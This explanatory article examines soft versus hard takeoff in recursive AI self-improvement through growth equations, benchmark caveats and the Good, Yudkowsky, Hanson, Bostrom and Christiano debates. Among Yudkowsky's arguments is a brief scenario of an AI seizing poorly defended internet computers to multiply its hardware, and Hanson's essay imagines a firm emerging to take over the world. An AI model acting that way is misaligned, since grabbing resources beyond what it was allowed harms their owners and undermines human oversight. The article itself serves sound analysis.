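# Soft and hard takeoff in recursive self-improvement: why gains may slow, and what self-editing AI agents have shown

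## What soft and hard takeoff mean, and the kinds of self-improvement loop

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, possibly including itself, and the improved systems carry out the next round. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. People who accept the idea disagree about its pace. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, with gains that speed up. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades and may be steady, slowing or mildly accelerating. Either kind can end in a plateau, where further rounds of improvement add little or nothing. A plateau can also come before AI has passed human ability.

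Other writers set different thresholds. The glossary entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, gives years or decades for a soft takeoff and minutes, days or months for a hard one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three bands, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets out: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). A three-month takeoff would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition but hard by LessWrong's. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and people time to test each more powerful system before the next one arrived. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that "slow" and "fast" confuse how smooth the curve is with when things happen, and would accept "soft" and "hard" instead.

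Recursive self-improvement also has a wide and a narrow meaning. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for everything from cases where people still do nearly all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains quickly fade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said AI could not yet do. The wide meaning is more useful for weighing evidence, since the narrow one would leave almost nothing to examine.

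### Speed, acceleration and ceiling

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three separate questions, which are how fast AI ability rises, whether the rise speeds up, and where it stops. Forethought's 2026 paper points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the progress curve would keep its shape. A rapid rise can also be short. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as plausible a burst of software progress that slows after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it.

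A simple equation keeps speed and acceleration apart:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the AI's ability and t is time in years, so dI/dt is the rate at which ability rises. The constant c is that rate when I equals 1. The exponent p determines how strongly ability affects the rate. If p is 0, ability has no effect and each year adds the same amount. If p is between 0 and 1, more capable systems improve AI faster, but doubling ability less than doubles the rate. If p is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate, and if p is greater than 1, the rate more than doubles.

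Suppose that ability starts at 1 and c is 1 per year.

| p | Ability after t years | After 1 year | After 4 years | Months taken by the first, second and third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 9 | 10, 14, 20 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 55 | 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | none: no finite value from year 2 | 7.0, 5.0, 3.5 |

The last column matters most for the takeoff dispute. With p = 0.5, each year adds more ability than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. Ability reaches 16 after 1.5 years, 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99 years.

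Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. It marks a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the real process. The approach to infinity also depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. If the generation time (the time one full round of the loop takes) cannot shrink towards zero, growth may be extremely fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

Changing c stretches or compresses the curve in time without changing its shape. With p = 1.5 and c = 0.01, the same accelerating curve takes two centuries to run its course, and the first doubling takes almost sixty years. With p = 0.5 and c = 100, ability grows ninefold in about two weeks, although every doubling is slower than the last. The second case is not a hard takeoff under this definition because its gains do not speed up, but people living through it might still be alarmed.

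Ability has no natural unit, so the value of p depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. The same history therefore gives p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the odds scale. Growth models of AI research partly avoid this problem by measuring software efficiency instead. They replace p with a related quantity, the returns parameter r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

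The question of where the rise stops needs one more symbol. Adding a ceiling K to the exponential case gives

dI/dt = c·I·(1 − I/K)

While I is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation behaves like plain exponential growth. As I nears K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. The result is an S-shaped curve whose early part shows almost no sign of the later slowdown. With K set at 1,000, and the same starting point and c as before, the S-curve reaches 2.71 after one year and the exponential reaches 2.72. After four years the figures are 52 and 55, a gap too small for any realistic measurement of AI ability to detect. After seven years they are 523 and 1,097, and after ten years they are 957 and about 22,000.

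A ceiling can cut off the p = 1.5 curve in the same way. It might come from the chips, the neural-network approach, the available training data, or some weakness in the AI that started the process. Anthropic concedes that the exponential trends in its own figures may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks a stall is unlikely and reports no sign of a bend so far. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve also shows no bend. Even a known ceiling would not rule out a hard takeoff if it were a million times higher than the starting point.

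### Model, scaffold and agent

The equations treat an AI as a single number, but real systems have parts, and what a loop can achieve depends on which part it changes. The core is the model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can call, its memory and the steps it follows. An agent is a model and a scaffold running together in a loop towards some goal. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", including *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

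A small bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the division of labour. SymPy's kernS function turns typed text into a mathematical expression. It crashed when a user gave it (2*x)/(x-1), because one line used the variable kern before it had a value. The user reported the crash in a few lines.

An agent might repair it like this. The scaffold sends the model the user's report and a list of available commands. The model's first output is a command to search the library for kernS. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. Later outputs open the right file, write a short script that reproduces the crash, and edit the code so that kern has a value before the faulty line uses it. The scaffold applies the edit and reruns the script, which now returns an expression instead of an error. The scaffold then submits the change.

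This repair does not change the model's weights. What the agent learned about kernS is in the scaffold's record of the session, and is lost with that record unless the scaffold saves it. A model whose weights do not change during an experiment is called a frozen model. An agent with a frozen model can still improve through changes to its scaffold. Suppose the scaffold submits repairs without running the library's existing tests. Adding a step that runs them would catch edits that fix one thing and break another. That step is a few lines of code, so the agent, which already writes code, could add it itself.

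### What the loop changes

In scaffold-only self-improvement, an agent rewrites its own scaffold while the model stays frozen. This loop is cheap, its rounds are short, and people can read every change, but it doesn't improve the model, which supplies most of the agent's skill. Forethought expects such a loop to yield some improvements and then run out of them, since better scaffolds are only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

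In other loops, AI improves the code and hardware used to produce models. For example, it could write faster training code or design a better chip. The 2025 Forethought analysis separates chip technology, where AI designs better chips, from chip production, where AI and robots build more of them. In each case, the AI that found the improvement gains little at first. The benefit comes when a company trains or runs a model on the improved code or hardware.

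A loop can also retrain the model. The model may write its own practice problems or grade its own answers, and a training run then uses these to adjust its weights. AI may also improve the method for training a successor from scratch. These gains are in the model itself, so they carry over to its later tasks, but the quality of the examples and grades limits them. For example, a model that marks its own wrong answers as right will reinforce its mistakes.

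Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how well the word "self" fits the field as a whole. It fits the scaffold loop most literally, because the agent edits the files that it will run on in the next round, though only part of the agent improves. It fits retraining when the model being retrained also supplied the examples. When the product is a successor trained from scratch, "self" refers to a lineage of models. When the loop improves training code or chips, the word fits only if the "self" is the entire research operation, including people and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends that broad reading, arguing that improvement can run through AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and infrastructure without any one AI rewriting itself.

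Researchers use the term "recursively self-improving" loosely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving. In 58%, the loop changed the system running it. In 28%, it changed a component that the system used later, and in the remaining 14%, it improved a separate target.

Calling self-improvement "recursive" implies that the improved system is also better at improving. A better final product does not establish this, because a fixed procedure can produce repeated gains without itself getting any better. A swap test checks for recursion directly by giving an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. In one such test, of a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9,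 which is evidence of recursion, but only across one step. Of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improver, 4 ran this comparison at a matched budget.

### What a benchmark score measures

Most of these comparisons rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. For agents that repair software, the standard benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a real report of a bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests used to mark the edit.

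Those hidden tests come in two sets. The first contains tests that fail on the faulty code and should pass once it is fixed. For the SymPy fault, such a test checks that kernS turns (2*x)/(x-1) into the correct expression. The second contains tests that already passed and must keep passing, which catches edits that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

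"Verified" means that people checked the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for vague reports and for tests that would reject a correct repair. Each task received three separate reviews. The final set has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. Most are small jobs. The reviewers estimated that an experienced programmer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

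A score depends on the model, the scaffold and the set of tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4's 2024 results ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The choice of tasks matters as much. GPT-4o in its best scaffold solved 16% of the original benchmark and, with the same scaffold, 33.2% of the Verified set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after the organisation upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and limits on text length. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate "bash only" ranking for comparing the models themselves.

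Self-improvement loops can also report gains that are due to luck, because they use scores to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a loop tries 99 modified agents, none of them truly better than the original, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept about four changes on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve, it will report a gain of about 2.5 times their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, that is a gain of five points even though no agent improved. Testing the final agent on tasks that weren't used in the selection avoids this problem, and 60% of the 90 studies did so. In a random sample that people coded by hand, the share was 45%.

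Even a clean percentage score cannot show an explosion, because it stops at 100. If an agent goes from failing one task in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, its score rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. That looks like a plateau on a chart, although the number of tasks the agent completes per failure has grown about tenfold each time. Measuring tasks per failure can mislead in the opposite direction. An agent that never failed would have an infinite score, but this would show only that it had mastered tasks of that kind.

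The highest score an agent can reach on SWE-bench Verified without having seen the answers is probably well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, such as tests that require a function name the task description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's identifier, reproduced the fix down to the line numbers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

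A curve that flattens at 80% or 90% on this test is therefore poor evidence for either soft or hard takeoff. A curve that flattens at 50% is more informative, because the loop has stopped producing gains even though many solvable tasks remain.

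## The argument before there were experiments, 1965 to 2018

Good (1965) made his argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine before 2000.

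The definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines than people can, but an explosion also requires each successor to design a better one in turn. Good left this repetition implicit, as Forethought points out. Each generation is a better designer than the last, but it starts from a better machine, so the next improvement may be harder to find. An explosion needs design skill to rise at least as fast as the difficulty of the work, and Good gave no argument that it would.

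The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a proof and named its missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 73rd is a thousand times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers added that the thesis need not hold forever, since a limited run of large enough steps would do.

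Feedback in business is often real but too weak to produce runaway growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a later forum essay, gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that cuts that cost by 3%. The firm can reinvest the $300,000 it saves each year, but it needs more than 16 years to recover what it spent on the research.

Good had another reason to expect a rapid change. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) guessed that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He favoured simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His argument depends on a size threshold, so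 it could hold even if machines never improved themselves.

### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

In the 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI rewriting its own thinking algorithms "should either flatline or blow up". He thought a soft takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and compared achieving one to flying through a keyhole.

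Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from processes in which the improver itself stays the same. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly steady or rising rate. Human brains, themselves almost unchanged, then produced knowledge and technology that grew roughly exponentially. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) considers what happens when the thing being improved also does the improving. His simplest illustration is a bond investor, who gets the same interest each year if he spends it but compound growth if he uses it to buy more bonds. He argued that if technology already grows exponentially when brains are fixed, it would be odd for the curve to keep the same shape once the brains improve too.

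Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would accelerate if the researchers behind it ran on the computers they were improving. If they need 18 months of thinking to double computer speed, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, so speed becomes infinite after three years. In the growth equation dI/dt = c·I^p, this corresponds to p = 2. Yudkowsky did not take the three-year figure literally, and expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

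He also expected progress to include sudden jumps. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent large numbers of them, and gain thousands of times more hardware within minutes. It might also reach the point where it understands AI theory as well as its makers do. The takeoff would stay soft only if diminishing returns cancelled each of these jumps at the right moment.

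The growth equation does not support the keyhole. For any p other than 1, with ability starting at 1, its solution is

I(t) = (1 + (1 − p)·c·t)^(1/(1 − p))

When p is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, so ability neither levels off nor becomes infinite in a finite time. The time needed for a given gain changes smoothly as p passes 1, as in the example of a thousandfold gain when c is 1 per year.

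| p | Years to a thousandfold gain | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | lengthen |
| 0.5 | 61 | lengthen |
| 0.75 | 18 | lengthen |
| 0.9 | 10 | lengthen |
| 1 | 6.9 | stay equal |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | shorten |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | shorten |

Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, but growth slows at any value below 1 and accelerates mildly over a range of values above it. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that the choice between flatline and explosion is a false dichotomy, because the growth rate can take any value.

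Yudkowsky replied in the comments that most possible rates of self-improvement are far too slow or too fast for people to follow, just as most temperatures in the universe are far too cold or too hot for them. This moved the argument from the shape of the curve to its timescale, which c sets in the equation without affecting the shape. If c could be anything, a takeoff lasting years would indeed be a coincidence.

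That argument is better than the keyhole one, but c is not drawn at random. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, pointed out that humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for parts even afterward. The process therefore starts at a human pace. It can speed up later, but it has to pass through the intermediate speeds unless something makes it jump. Goetz also asked why no negative feedback would slow the loop. Yudkowsky challenged him to name a plausible mechanism other than diminishing returns, and asked why the AI would not remove it. But diminishing returns alone are enough to produce the slowing curves in the table.

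A third commenter, luzr, doubted that an AI's mind would be mostly code. Luzr suggested that the program would be small and already well optimised, and that the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that the AI could not easily reorganise. This is a fair description of today's models and their weights. It does not rule out recursive self-improvement, since an AI can still help train a successor, as luzr acknowledged. But training a successor takes far longer than editing a file, so each round of improvement that AI companies can run on their models takes much longer than the rounds Yudkowsky had in mind.

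### His best reply

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replaced the two outcomes with three. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the AI equivalent is an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, as in the world economy, and he called this "intelligence combustion". An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and a very short cycle.

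The reactor example shows how much the length of the cycle matters. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff similarly depends on improvements that an AI can use at once, such as better code or rented computers, rather than ones that take years, such as a new chip factory.

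His main evidence that k would be large came from human evolution. If each step in intelligence were much harder than the one before, the later steps should have taken much longer. On the dates he used, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Brain size appears to have grown steadily or with moderate acceleration over that time. The human brain is also about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Larger brains use more energy, so natural selection would not have kept favoring them unless the extra thinking still brought a substantial benefit.

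Suppose this reading is right and natural selection, pushing with constant force, raised ability at a constant rate. If the force then becomes proportional to ability, growth is exponential (p = 1). A moderately accelerating record would put p somewhat above 1. Taken at face value, then, the evidence is against a fizzle, but it puts p close to the border between combustion and explosion.

The fossil record is hard to interpret because nobody has a unit for comparing the mental gain between one pair of fossils with the gain between another. Selection for intelligence probably also strengthened over time, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so gains could have looked steady even if they were getting harder to achieve. He replied that this effect could only be limited, since mutations with very small benefits rarely spread through a population. He also argued that engineers should find it easier to increase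 intelligence than evolution did because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead.

The 2013 paper kept a softened form of the dichotomy, "bottleneck or breakthrough". Yudkowsky now allowed that some AIs might improve themselves slowly and steadily, but thought they would occupy a narrow border between the two and move through it towards an explosion. That follows if returns rise with ability, but if p stays below 1, an AI can improve itself indefinitely without getting closer to an explosion. In the paper's illustrative scenario, an exploding AI works out how to predict the structures of proteins and uses this to build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020 without any self-improvement loop, though this doesn't refute the argument about returns.

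### Hanson's case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's position as a gradual AI revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people invent many technologies, each a starting point for others. Gears led to the steam engine, and the steam engine led to the railway. No single inventor or firm captured the whole process.

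*Fund UberTool?*, the Hanson essay that opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary company that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the tools to itself, use each improved version to make the next, and emerge only when it is ready to take over the world. Hanson argued that tools already help to improve other tools throughout the economy. Bursts of mutual improvement happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and at most three in all of history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Many of Engelbart's ideas proved right, but his laboratory did not outgrow the rest of the industry.

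On this view, an AI that improves itself is one more producer among many, competing with researchers around the world who sell, copy and build on one another's discoveries. A general improvement in AI comes from many separate advances, and no project is likely to make more than a small share of them.

Yudkowsky replied that throughout this history, nobody could improve the human brain. Firms could hire more people, but not people with brains three times as large. He thought that larger, faster and above all better-designed minds would bring far greater returns than more minds, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. If so, one project with a better design could outpace many with ordinary ones, and trends from an economy of fixed brains would be a poor guide. Economists call a version of this objection the Lucas critique, which holds that a pattern observed under one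 set of conditions may break when the conditions change.

Hanson distrusted such reasoning because it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions for a future that nobody can check. He preferred to start from four past changes in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another transition could arrive within a century, take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky objected that other people chose different historical comparisons and got different answers, as Ray Kurzweil did when he extrapolated from Moore's law.

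Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could settle which comparison was right, but they disagreed less about eventual speed than the words "gradual" and "explosion" suggest. Even gradual growth can be fast, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. They disagreed more sharply about whether one project could pull away from everyone else. Yudkowsky's argument for this depends on large private gains from a better design, and Hanson's argument against it depends on those gains being small, numerous and easy to copy. Whether takeoff is fast or slow, it could be widely shared or dominated by one company.

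### Bostrom's ratio and Christiano's doubling times

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom separated the effort that goes into improving an AI from the difficulty of the work:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. It can come from people, other machines or the AI itself. Recalcitrance is the AI's resistance to improvement, so the same effort yields less when it is high. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point where the AI's own contribution overtakes everyone else's.

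The ratio shows the gap in Good's argument. He in effect assumed that recalcitrance would not rise faster than optimization power. Suppose that after the crossover, optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If it rises as the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5 and growth is slower than exponential. If it falls as intelligence rises, p is above 1 and there is an explosion.

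Bostrom gave an example in which it falls. An AI's capacity doubles every 18 months while people work on it with constant effort. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. At the crossover the AI's contribution equals the human one, and it grows with capacity from then on. With capacity I set to 1 at the crossover and time in months, this gives

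dI/dt = 0.0385·I·(1 + I)

In the bracket, 1 is the human effort and I is the AI's. The human term soon becomes negligible, which leaves growth with p = 2. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when the equation makes it infinite.

Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) much more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries). He argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low around human level because a single missing insight could be holding the whole system back. A new AI might also find a large stock of unused hardware or read the world's libraries. These are reasons to expect a quick burst of gains, but weaker reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low, because an AI can learn what is in the libraries only once and has to wait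 for more hardware after using the spare stock.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition that did not require measuring intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

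This "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. An economy that doubled in four years, then in two, then in one would be eight times its original size after seven years. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it reached the abilities that worried Yudkowsky, so his slow takeoff would have large effects earlier than a fast one.

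Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one because it is already useful, so progress will speed up before the excellent one arrives. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the human brain, which has much the same broad anatomy as a chimpanzee's but led to agriculture and spaceflight. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, but companies would be trying to make each AI useful, so they would be less likely to miss a large, easy gain.

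Output is still an imperfect test. Yudkowsky later objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was powerful enough to take over. There would then be no four-year doubling of output, even though AI ability had risen gradually. Christiano's definition measures how much warning people would get from economic growth, which may differ from how smoothly AI improves.

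### Diminishing returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argued in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that machine design might resemble chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line. Suppose that intelligence has the same effect on the design of machines, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

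dI/dt = c·log I

After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T·log T. Going from 100 units of time to 1,000 multiplies intelligence by about 15, compared with 10 under linear growth. Such an AI would keep improving itself forever without an intelligence explosion. Gains slow more sharply in the fizzle described in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, because the logarithm limits the total gain instead of the rate. An AI that invests a million units of work gets back about 13.8, and reinvesting those 13.8 adds only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

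One reply is that the straight line comes from the logarithmic Elo scale. Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but that does not mean skill at designing machines must enter the equation on a similar scale. Another reply is that the result depends on the method. *Hard Takeoff* reports Michael Vassar's observation that people gain chess rank roughly in proportion to their hours of study, while a search program needs exponentially more computation. Yudkowsky attributed this to the fact that the program Deep Blue searched through raw positions, whereas Garry Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game. Better methods helped programs too. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

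The chess programs also did not improve themselves, since people wrote them throughout. Their record can show how skill responds to more computation and better algorithms, but not how quickly a better designer finds the next algorithm. Felten found diminishing returns "very plausible" based on complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. He concluded more firmly, and correctly, that Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified.

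The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made the fullest case that a hard takeoff is a strong claim and needs more evidence than its supporters have offered. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so an explosion in months would need a much rarer kind of growth, and that growth would have to last. A well-known 1960 model fitted accelerating growth to the world's population and projected an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

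Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the semiconductor industry put in more labour and money as its research productivity fell eighteenfold.

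That last figure is less damaging to Bostrom's model than it looks. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it grew about three millionfold over the period, while yearly research effort grew about eighteenfold. Recalcitrance, in Bostrom's sense, still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Allowing for the extra effort lowers the p in his example from 2 to about 1.8, which still produces an explosion. The outcome depends on whether inputs grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, and having AI do the research is one way to increase them. However, the calculation favors a hard takeoff because it assumes that AI can supply everything needed to make a better chip, including the factories.

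In drug research, by contrast, productivity fell more than fortyfold in five decades, so spending had to double about every nine years just to keep the number of new drugs constant. Putting the products of that research back into it would not have started an explosion. Thorstad's examples therefore rule out any general presumption that feedback leads to runaway growth, but they do not show that feedback must fade in AI research. He criticized the claim that growth would be sustained until AI far exceeded human intelligence, and set aside weaker claims about faster economic growth as contentious but worth serious study.

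## Growth models of AI research, 2020 to 2025

The eighteenfold figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity in a range of industries. The paper reported that research effort rises substantially in every case studied, while each researcher's contribution to progress falls.

Bloom and colleagues' broadest case is the American economy. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. To measure effort, they divided yearly investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men, which roughly estimates how many researchers the money could employ. Between 1948 and 2014, effort grew by 5.15% a year, or roughly thirtyfold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing the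 productivity growth rate by the effort growth rate gives 0.27, a rough estimate of the returns parameter r. This means each doubling of effort went with about a quarter of a doubling in productivity. Their own method gives an r of 0.32.

For chips, r is much higher, at about 5, because capacity doubled every two years while research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but chip capacity, unlike American productivity, still grew much faster than research effort.

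### The research equation

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, had proposed the standard equation for research in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks software efficiency S, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. The simplest assumption would be that a given research effort E always raises S by the same percentage each year:

(1/S)·dS/dt = a·E

The left side is the growth rate of S, and the constant a sets the pace. This cannot be right for the American economy, where thirty times the effort would have made productivity grow thirty times as fast. Jones's equation adds two exponents:

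(1/S)·dS/dt = a·S^(−β)·E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth that the same effort produces. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth, but if λ is 0.5, growth rises to only 1.4 times as much.

To find r, set λ to 1 and multiply both sides by β·S^β. The left side becomes the rate of change of S^β:

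d(S^β)/dt = a·β·E

So S^β rises linearly with the total effort spent so far. Once that total is large, doubling it doubles S^β, so S doubles 1/β times. For other values of λ, the same calculation with steadily growing effort gives r = λ/β.

The equation becomes a takeoff model when AI does the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing.

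Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The pair finish the second doubling in 1.5 months, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

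In the research equation, this means that effort rises with efficiency. If H is the fixed stock of chips, then E = H·S, and

(1/S)·dS/dt = a·H^λ·S^(λ−β)

As S rises, the growth rate increases if λ is greater than β (r > 1) and decreases if λ is smaller (r < 1). In the simpler growth equation dI/dt = c·I^p, p equals 1 + λ − β.

Every doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1, this factor is 0.89 if r is 1.2 and 1.35 if r is 0.7. Suppose that the first doubling takes one month. If r is 1.2, the total time in months is

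1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + 0.71 + … = 1/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2

Each term is the same fraction of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a little over nine months. If r is 0.7, the series is 1 + 1.35 + 1.81 + 2.44 + … Every term is at least a month, so the total grows without limit.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Time for infinitely many |
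|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years | 91 years | no finite time |
| 1 | equally long | 10 months | 20 months | no finite time |
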